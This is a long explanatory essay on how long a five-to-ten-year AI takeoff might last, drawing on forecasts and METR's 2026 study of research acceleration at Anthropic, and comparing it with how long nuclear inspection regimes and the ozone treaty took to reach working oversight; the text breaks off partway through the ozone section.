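# Which governance and oversight actions are feasible in a five-to-ten-year AI takeoff

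## What a five-to-ten-year takeoff is and how to time an institution's response

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that substantially speeds up AI research to AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which researchers build better AI, that AI does more of the research, and the next improvement comes sooner. Nobody knows how long the transition would take, and forecasters' estimates range from months to decades.

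The length of a takeoff matters to governments because laws, treaties and inspectorates take time to set up. In a three-month takeoff, the rules would stay largely the same from start to finish. In a fifty-year takeoff, governments could build almost any institution they wanted, even if their first one or two attempts failed. In a takeoff of five to ten years, some institutions would be running before the end, while others would still be waiting for countries to ratify them. The best guide to which institutions would be ready is past experience with nuclear inspections, the ozone treaty, the weapons conventions, and newer attempts at AI law, auditing and chip control. Comparing those cases with a takeoff requires defining when a takeoff starts and ends, and which date in an institution's life counts as the date it worked.

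### What counts as fast or slow

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* summarizes his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). During this period AI reaches what Bostrom called the crossover, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes as the level where most inputs to further improvement come from the AI itself. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, timed nearly the same step but used "slow" for anything from years to decades. A seven-year takeoff is therefore moderate on one scale and slow on the other, so it is safer to give the number of years.

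Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that uses economic output instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a slow takeoff, the world would therefore get a few years of extraordinary growth as a warning before growth becomes explosive. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. AI Impacts checked historical estimates for periods in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and none since.

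The test can miss gradual progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. In an invented example, AI starts at 1% of output and quadruples every year while the rest stays constant. Total output goes from 100 to 103, 115, 163 and then 355. It more than doubles in the fourth year, with no four-year doubling beforehand, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. A government watching total output would have had very little warning.

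Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy measures ability more directly. It measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that an organisation could make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson estimates the length of this period by dividing the increase in "effective compute" it requires by the rate at which effective compute grows. Effective compute is the quantity of processing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that it must increase by a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight orders of magnitude seemed plausible.

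With human effort alone, effective compute in the largest training run would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the crossing would take eight years. A more careful model of human effort, with more of its bottlenecks, raised the estimate to twelve. Including AI's help with the research cut it to five, and averaging over the uncertainty in the inputs lowered the median to about three. Davidson's final odds were 50% for three years or less, 80% for ten or less and 90% for twenty or less. Interpolating between those figures gives roughly a one-in-six chance that the crossing takes between five and ten years. Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence would follow in less than another year.

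### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has a more detailed model of the later part of the transition, with three stages.

The first ends with an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead define this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group originally estimated when it would arrive by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, a trend tracked by the Berkeley nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). In August 2026 they added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

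In stage two, AI improves at research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing all its human researchers. How long this takes depends on how good the AI's taste already is when coding is automated, how quickly that taste improves, and how short the company is of computing power for experiments.

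Stage three runs from there to superintelligence, which the model defines as AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The outcome of this stage depends on a single ratio, *b*, which is the time that one doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes *T*, then *n* doublings take *T*(1 − *bⁿ*)/(1 − *b*). For illustration, if *T* is six months and *b* is 0.7, ten doublings take about 19 months, and the total stays under 20 months however many more follow. If *b* is 1.2 instead, the same ten doublings take 13 years.

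Both values of *b* come from the group's own work. The model behind *AI 2027* had a *b* of about 0.7. The December 2025 version had 1.2 in its median case, counting only improvements in taste, though *b* was below 1 in 38% of its simulations. Growing stocks of chips and better coding speed up progress in either case, so 13 years is too long as a forecast. But a modest disagreement about how fast ideas get harder to find is enough to change the length of a takeoff from months to a decade.

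In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, estimated how long it would take to get from full automation of coding to superintelligence. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26% chance of under one year and a 43% chance of under three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The remaining 40% covers every longer outcome, including four-year takeoffs, thirty-year takeoffs and ones that stall, so the chance of a five-to-ten-year takeoff is below 40% on this estimate.

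These odds aren't directly comparable with a takeoff as defined above, because Lifland starts counting when AI has taken over all coding, and the takeoff starts earlier, when AI substantially speeds up research. In August 2026, Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was still January 2030. If AI was already noticeably speeding up research in 2026, then even a two-year run from the Automated Coder to superintelligence would have made the takeoff about six years long under the definition above. On those numbers, five to ten years was close to the middle of Lifland's expectations in August, but it no longer was three months later.

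### The November 2026 revision

Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied internal performance data, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. An Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), quotes METR's report as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

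*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the pace of capabilities growth implies a much larger speed-up in research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If capabilities growth doubles its pace while compute growth keeps its old pace, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas are found first, keeping up the new pace also takes more help every month, so Cotra estimates that labour has sped up around tenfold. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

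In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. They read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months before, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4%. All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Previously Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of that happening before 2029. They also put a 35–65% chance on AI beating top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

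Several methods gave similar dates. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, has a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also match a much smaller speed-up in May. These estimates aren't independent, since most rely on the same company's data. The group also could not determine why its model had been so far off, which is a reason to treat its new dates as tentative.

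### Reasons to doubt the short forecasts

Some of the best reasons for caution come from METR itself. The central figure is two, but it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included, as Lorica notes. A computer can grade most of the tasks, and messy work may not have sped up as much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says in its introduction that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's staff reported early signs of this.

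Earlier in the year more ordinary explanations were available. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A gain of that kind may happen once and stop. In May Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to speed up progress much, and that it was too early to call. METR's study answers part of this, because it could see unreleased models. On public models alone, one can still argue for a single jump with the release of Anthropic's Mythos and an unchanged rate otherwise, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement,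 AI building its own successors.)

Not everyone who takes the acceleration seriously expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note by Thomas Kwa from February 2026, gives a longer timeline. It cuts the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. If AI can do a fraction *f* of the work almost instantly and humans must do the rest, research labour speeds up by 1/(1 − *f*). Kwa took *f* to be between a quarter and a half in January 2026, a speed-up of 1.33 to 2. At 99% the speed-up is a hundredfold, and the median date for reaching that is 2032. Kwa built the model to date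 the automation of research, and it does not cover what follows. But if takeoff is counted from when AI noticeably helps research, the six years to near-total automation already make it longer than five years. Kwa adds that any reasonable model should predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

Some forecasters think even ten years is too short. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and under another definition of human-level AI it was 2116. Counted from 2026, even the earlier date implies a takeoff of more than twenty years. The answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year by which it would reach a given probability. The academics answered about three years before METR's study came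 out, and outperforming humans at every task is a demanding milestone, so the very large gap between their forecasts and the AI Futures Project's is due partly to differences in evidence and partly to differences in definition.

A five-to-ten-year takeoff therefore falls between the two camps' central forecasts. METR's study is good evidence that research at one leading company has sped up. The length of the takeoff depends on whether that speed-up compounds, and one year of data is weak evidence on that.

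### How a takeoff could still last five to ten years

One way is that something other than researchers' labour runs short. Experiments are the obvious candidate, because a company that gains a million automated researchers but no extra chips can't run all the experiments they propose without long delays. How much this matters is disputed. Cotra's calculation gives labour and experiments equal weight. METR's simpler model gives labour a share of 0.12 to 0.35. Even at the top of that range, labour would need to speed up about fourteenfold to produce a 2.5-fold gain in algorithms, and in the middle it would need to speed up roughly fiftyfold. So if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, either labour counts for more than Kwa assumed or Anthropic's staff are working at speeds that few of them report.

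Training also takes time. A better algorithm has no effect until someone trains a model with it, and when Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their model in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely. Increasing the chip supply takes even longer because it requires more factories and power stations, which have longer lead times than software. Davidson's growth rate falls from 0.7 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year once the largest training run can no longer use a growing share of the world's AI chips.

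Firms and offices take time to put AI to use. A hospital that spends four years changing its procedures, for example, delays the effects of AI but not what AI can do. Slow adoption therefore lengthens a takeoff measured by output, but it lengthens one measured by ability only to the extent that slower sales leave less money for chips. Open Philanthropy's model does not include these adoption lags.

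METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. The finding also covers only one year, so it provides little evidence about whether chip factories will limit acceleration in 2030.

The other way is deliberate slowing. The AI Futures Project's short forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technology allows, so they don't cover what happens if governments or companies hold back. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI's capabilities more slowly, in the same weeks that METR was measuring a doubling, as Chan and Huamani report. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, for which they have written a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

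Bottlenecks and a deliberate slowdown give institutions extra time in different ways. Bottlenecks delay the takeoff without anyone having to act, but nobody controls how long they last, and one good idea for running experiments more efficiently could end the delay. A deliberate slowdown has to come from an institution that already works. If the extra years depend on an agreement to go slowly, that agreement cannot take seven years to negotiate and start enforcing.

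Institutions may also need to act before the takeoff ends. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a given ability from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come well before superintelligence. A measure's intervention window is the part of the takeoff in which it can still be put in place and change the outcome, and this window can be much shorter than the takeoff.

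### Five dates for every institution

An institution's measured speed depends heavily on the start and end points chosen. Using the same five dates for every case makes the comparison fair. In an invented example, an AI system blacks out a national power grid, and a group of governments decides that large data centres must declare their training runs to an inspectorate.

| Date | What has to happen | Invented case |
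|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Decision-makers take the danger seriously enough to consider costly measures | January 2028 |
| Start of talks or drafting | Negotiators or officials begin work on a text | September 2028 |
| Agreement | The parties sign, or a legislature adopts the text | June 2030 |
| Entry into force | The text becomes legally binding | February 2032 |
| Working oversight | Someone independent can check compliance and act on what they find | March 2034 |

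The treaty was signed two years and five months after the alarm, and newspapers would report that as the world's response time. It took six years and two months from the alarm to have an inspector who could walk into a data centre, compare its logs with its declarations and report a breach to someone with power to punish it. In the three years and nine months between the two, a company could have carried out an undeclared training run with nobody in a position to notice. If the takeoff had begun with the blackout and lasted five years, the treaty would have been in force by the end, but nobody would have checked compliance.

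A measure's lead time is the time from the decision to build it until oversight is working. Here that is five and a half years, counting the opening of talks as the decision.

Signing an agreement and establishing working oversight need separate dates because they have different requirements. Governments can sign once they have the political will and a text vague enough for everyone to accept. Oversight requires a budget, trained staff, a right of entry and a technical method of telling a declared training run from a hidden one. The inspectorate has to obtain these after the alarm has faded, often from legislatures that had no part in the talks. A quick signature is therefore weak evidence that an inspectorate will follow quickly, and may even suggest a delay if negotiators got it by leaving the hard questions about inspection for later.

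The definition of the last date requires both checking and acting, and METR's work at Anthropic shows why. METR is independent and described its access to Anthropic's internal data as unprecedented. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models of mid-July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This was real checking, but METR came by invitation, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published, and a nonprofit has no authority to make anyone stop. The arrangement therefore falls short of working oversight as defined here.

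Not every case has all five dates. A ministry can issue an export control that binds within days, so agreement and entry into force nearly coincide. A voluntary audit never enters into force, and a law can enter into force years before most of its duties apply. The alarm is the least precise of the five dates, because people worry about most dangers long before anyone with power does. The best option is to tie it to a documented event, such as an official report or a vote. The last date stays blank if nobody has ever gained the power to check and to act, even if the agreement was signed long ago.

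## Nuclear arms control and inspections since 1946

Proposals for an international AI inspectorate usually take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. They made their first inspection in 1962, seventeen years after Hiroshima, and could not inspect most of Western Europe until 1978. Other nuclear agreements look much quicker. In July 1963 three governments took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on most kinds of nuclear test, and in 1988 American and Soviet inspectors entered each other's missile bases a month after the treaty allowing this took effect. The difference in speed depends partly on which dates one counts and partly on how much there was to verify.

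### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt at control was the most ambitious. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share nuclear science once enforceable safeguards existed, and asked the new United Nations to take up the problem. That declaration is a reasonable date for the alarm. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal then worked out what the safeguards would have to be. Its report of March 1946 rejected inspection of national nuclear industries as inadequate on its own, since most of the steps that lead to nuclear power also lead towards a bomb. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, recounts that the committee wanted an international authority to own or operate every plant that could make bomb material. (David Fischer was a South African diplomat who helped draft the IAEA's statute and then worked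 there for 25 years.)

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He added a requirement that countries that broke the rules were sure to be punished, with no government able to veto the punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying atomic weapons before setting up international controls, the reverse of Baruch's order.

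Baruch's plan would have introduced control in stages, with the United States giving up its bombs at an unspecified date once the system worked. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while only the United States still had the bomb. Gromyko wanted every country to outlaw nuclear weapons first, destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force, and only then organise controls. The United States would then have disarmed without being able to tell whether anyone else was arming. Either order left one side exposed during the transition, and better inspection technology would not have changed that. The commission's scientists had already reported that they saw no technical reason why control couldn't work.

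The veto was just as hard to settle. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can block the Council's decisions. Baruch thought a country could seize a plant and build a bomb in three months to a year, which left little time for debate. The Soviet government regarded agreement among the great powers as the foundation of the United Nations, and it could expect the United States and its allies to outvote it on any body without a veto. The United States had itself insisted on a veto a year earlier so that other countries could not order American troops into a war.

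On the last day of 1946, the commission adopted a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto stopped it in the Security Council. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed periodic inspections of declared plants. These were much like the inspections that most countries accepted two decades later, but they would also have covered the superpowers. The United States and its allies thought the proposal too weak. The UN suspended the commission's work in November 1949, after about 200 sessions.

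A better sequence would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, quotes Gromyko, forty years later, as certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Some American officials also misjudged how long they had. Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, guessed that the Soviet Union would need twenty years, while the scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant guessed three or four. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. By 1953, as Fischer explains, it seemed too late to verify that neither side had hidden a stock of weapons or bomb material, so abolishing the bomb under inspection was no longer feasible.

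### From a speech to an inspector

In a speech to the UN on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed something smaller, an agency that would hold nuclear material donated by the powers and supply it for peaceful uses. He said one advantage was that governments could start without first agreeing on a complete system of worldwide inspection.

American officials handed the Soviet ambassador an outline in March 1954. Moscow at first refused to take part, so the United States began drafting with seven friendly countries, and the Soviet Union joined in July 1955. The group, enlarged to twelve, finished most of the statute in eight weeks in early 1956. Eighty-one countries approved it that October, and it came into force on 29 July 1957, less than four years after the speech.

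The new agency had a board, a budget and a legal right to inspect, but for several years it "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", as Fischer wrote elsewhere. In 1958 the United States agreed to supply reactors to Western Europe under inspections by Euratom, the European Communities' own nuclear body. That removed the IAEA's largest prospective client and the Soviet Union's main reason to want IAEA inspectors, which was to have West Germany monitored. The Soviet Union then sided with India, which mistrusted international controls on its young nuclear programme. In June 1958 the two countries and their supporters tried to stop the agency from setting up a safeguards division, but lost by 17 votes to 6. The following January the board spent several days arguing over one small Japanese research reactor.

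The IAEA's board approved a general safeguards system on 31 January 1961, according to *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961). The system covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, which in practice meant research and experimental reactors. The rules for inspectors' conduct were not ready until June. In 1962 an inspector finally went to Norway to verify the design of a research reactor, more than eight years after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech and about five years after the IAEA's statute came into force.

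Drafting sped up as soon as the Soviet Union changed its position. In June 1963 its delegate astonished the board by supporting safeguards. The board extended them to reactors of any size in February 1964 and approved a redesigned system in 1965. It added plants that reprocess spent fuel in 1966 and plants that make fuel in 1968. Fischer attributes the Soviet change mainly to worry about West Germany's nuclear programme, and partly to the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis and regret at having helped China towards a bomb.

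Suppliers had leverage as well. The United States began insisting on IAEA inspections when it renewed its nuclear supply agreements outside Euratom. Nearly every customer objected, but they needed the fuel. The number of countries with agency agreements rose from 11 in mid-1964 to 32 in mid-1970.

### What an inspector does

Most inspection work is accounting. The IAEA and the government divide each plant into areas, and the operator records all the nuclear material that enters and leaves each one. The expected stock is the opening stock plus receipts minus shipments. At intervals the operator stops and measures the actual stock, and the inspector checks the records against independent measurements. Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 350 kg. The expected stock is then 450 kg. If the operator measures 448 kg, the 2 kg difference is "material unaccounted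 for". It may be residue in the pipes or an error on the scales, or someone may have taken it.

The method works well for fuel rods, which an inspector can count, and less well for liquids and powders. In 1967 ten inspectors tried it on ten tons of spent fuel at a reprocessing plant in New York State, and the unexplained difference was less than 0.3% of the material. That is a good result for a small batch, but at a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 0.3% is 24 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so at that scale honest records alone cannot rule out theft.

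Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. After measuring the contents of a store, an inspector can close it with a numbered metal seal. If the seal is intact on the next visit, the inspector doesn't have to measure everything again. Inspectors also take samples, more than a thousand a year by 2007, and send them to a laboratory outside Vienna for chemical analysis.

Governments restricted inspection visits from the start. Under the 1961 rules, a routine inspection required at least a week's notice. The host country could refuse a particular inspector, choose the airport and the route, and send its own officials along. An inspector who finds something wrong reports it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The agency's board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to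 remove.

### A test ban in ten days

Fallout prompted the next agreement. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. By May of that year Eisenhower was discussing a halt to testing with the National Security Council, as *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) documents. In the summer of 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva to determine whether monitoring could detect secret tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on 31 October 1958 and stopped testing for nearly three years.

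The talks stalled over underground tests. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, and American negotiators believed that only a visit to the site could settle doubtful cases. The United States usually asked for twenty visits a year, later for eight to ten, and President Kennedy was prepared to consider five. The Soviet Union offered two or three, and at times none. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more eager for an agreement, but they still disagreed on the number of visits. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

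On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said that he would accept a test ban covering only the atmosphere, space and the sea. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* credits the breakthrough to this narrower scope. Debris from an atmospheric test drifts across borders, where other countries can collect it, so the ban needed no on-site inspections. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and had a text by 25 July. Ministers signed it on 5 August, and it came into force on 10 October. The treaty had no inspectorate, but limited oversight worked from the first day because each power could monitor the others with detectors it already owned and withdraw if it caught them cheating.

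The ten days understate how long the partial ban took. The United States had floated a similar ban in 1959. In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests without inspections, but Moscow turned it down (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). Agreement on the tests that were easy to verify was delayed for four years while governments argued about underground tests. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty also had drawbacks. Kennedy won over the American military chiefs by promising them a vigorous programme of underground tests, which continued for three decades. With the fallout mostly gone, public pressure for a full ban faded. Governments completed a comprehensive treaty only in 1996, and it has never come into force.

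### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in October 1958. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish text calling for a treaty, and that vote is a reasonable date for when the alarm was raised. Negotiations started in 1965. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers, and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and agrees to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material.

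Each of those members then needed its own agreement with the IAEA. The treaty gave the first members 180 days to start negotiating and another 18 months to finish. An IAEA committee of 48 countries took only eight months to write a standard text, finishing by March 1971, and Finland's agreement was in force early in 1972.

The countries that worried their neighbours most were slower. West Germany, Japan and several others refused to ratify the treaty until they knew what inspectors would be allowed to see. They feared industrial espionage and resented that their competitors in the United States, Britain and France would face no compulsory inspections. Euratom's members wanted Euratom to do the inspections and the IAEA to make only spot checks. The two bodies reached a compromise in 1973, Euratom's non-nuclear members ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan followed in 1976. IAEA inspections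 in most of Western Europe began in 1978, about sixteen years after the Irish resolution and eight after the treaty came into force. These delays were not unusual, since richer countries took more than nine years on average to conclude their agreements.

Fuel supply again helped end the delay. Fischer (2007) notes that the treaty would have barred the United States from supplying fuel to reactors in Belgium, Italy and West Germany until those countries accepted full safeguards.

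The reluctant countries also won two concessions. Inspectors would check nuclear material only in plants that the government had declared, and on routine visits they would see only agreed "strategic points" within those plants. The IAEA could go further with a special inspection, but it rarely tried one. Although the drawbacks of these limits became clear twenty years later, West Germany and Japan might have stayed out without them, and the treaty would have been worth little without those two countries.

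### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material. Iraq was also running a large weapons programme, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre near Baghdad that the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors had no right to look in those buildings. The programme came to light in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had given inspectors access to the whole country.

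The IAEA's accounting had been correct for the material it covered, but nobody was looking for material or plants that Iraq hadn't declared. The agency began reforms in 1993 and introduced some in 1995 under its existing legal powers, including collecting dust samples at places where inspectors already had access. Wider access needed new consent from each country. On 15 May 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model text for agreements granting that access.

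A country with the protocol must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places to resolve questions, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. The agency's laboratory can identify these elements in amounts of about a millionth of a billionth of a gram, which makes the evidence very hard to remove.

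Australia's Additional Protocol came into force in December 1997, six years after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The protocol for European Union members without nuclear weapons came into force in April 2004, thirteen years after the discovery. The protocol is also voluntary, so a government that is hiding nuclear work can decline it. Iran signed one in 2003, applied it without ratifying it, and stopped applying it in 2006.

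Detecting a violation does not guarantee that anyone can act on it. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. The agency's board demanded access to two more sites, and when North Korea refused, the board referred the case to the UN Security Council. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

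### Missile inspections within a month

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the best evidence that inspections can start quickly once a treaty is in force. The Soviet Union had been deploying a new missile, the SS-20, that could reach any city in Western Europe. In response, NATO decided in December 1979 to install 572 American missiles, while offering to negotiate. Talks opened in November 1981, collapsed two years later and resumed in 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. He came to accept the foreign inspectors that earlier leaders had refused, and he and President Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It came into force on 1 June 1988, and inspections began on 1 July.

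Much of the preparation took place before the treaty was in force. The treaty specified where inspectors could go and how much notice they had to give, and the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and bases when they signed it. The United States set up an inspection agency in January 1988, before the Senate voted. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 km, so after the deadline for destroying them, a single such missile would prove a violation. To verify a numerical limit, inspectors would have to know the total.

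By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's supervision. The destruction took about three years, but inspections began more than eight years after NATO's 1979 decision to deploy missiles in Europe while negotiating limits on them.

| Measure | Alarm | Start of talks | Agreement | Entry into force | Working oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
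| Baruch Plan | November 1945 | June 1946 | None | None | None |
| IAEA and first safeguards | December 1953 | March 1954 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 1962 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | May 1954 | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | October 1963, with each side's own detectors |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1961 | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 1972 in the first countries, 1978 in most of Western Europe |
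| Additional Protocol | 1991 | 1993 | May 1997 | From December 1997, country by country | From 1998, country by country |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | December 1979 | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 |

Each of these measures took at least six years to go from alarm to working oversight. The quickest, the Additional Protocol, built on an inspectorate that had existed for three decades. A few of the alarm dates are debatable, especially the test ban's. If the count starts at the opening of talks instead, the test ban took five years, but the missile treaty still took more than six and a half.

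### How inspections ended under New START

Verification also has to last. American and Russian inspections of long-range nuclear forces under the 1991 START treaty ended when the treaty expired on 5 December 2009. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed its successor, New START, in April 2010, after about a year of talks. It came into force in February 2011, and inspections resumed that April. Both governments wanted a new treaty and had fifteen years' practice at inspecting each other, but they still went sixteen months without inspections.

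According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, New START was the first treaty that let inspectors count the warheads on an individual missile at short notice. The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, after its invasion of Ukraine had badly damaged relations. The American government then had to rely on estimates. It judged that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

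In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply. It had been in force for fifteen years, with inspectors at work for nine of those years. For the first time in decades, no treaty limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reported in February 2026 that no talks on a replacement were under way.

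## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Every country has ratified it. Countries agreed to it thirteen years after the first scientific warning, and rich countries kept making the main chemicals for another eight years. Its reputation for speed comes from the formal talks, which took only nine and a half months.

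### From the first warning to the end of production

Those chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and solvents for cleaning microchips. CFCs are non-toxic, don't burn and react with almost nothing. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, realised that this stability was dangerous. Most gases break down or rain out in the lower atmosphere, but CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and releases chlorine. Two scientists in Michigan had suggested a year earlier that chlorine there could keep destroying ozone for decades.

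The United States acted first. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate, without conclusive proof, any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, according to Senate testimony by Richard Benedick, the former chief US negotiator (Benedick, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans but still allowed them in refrigerators, foam and solvents. The alarm can reasonably be dated to the 1977 law, although many other governments were not worried until later.

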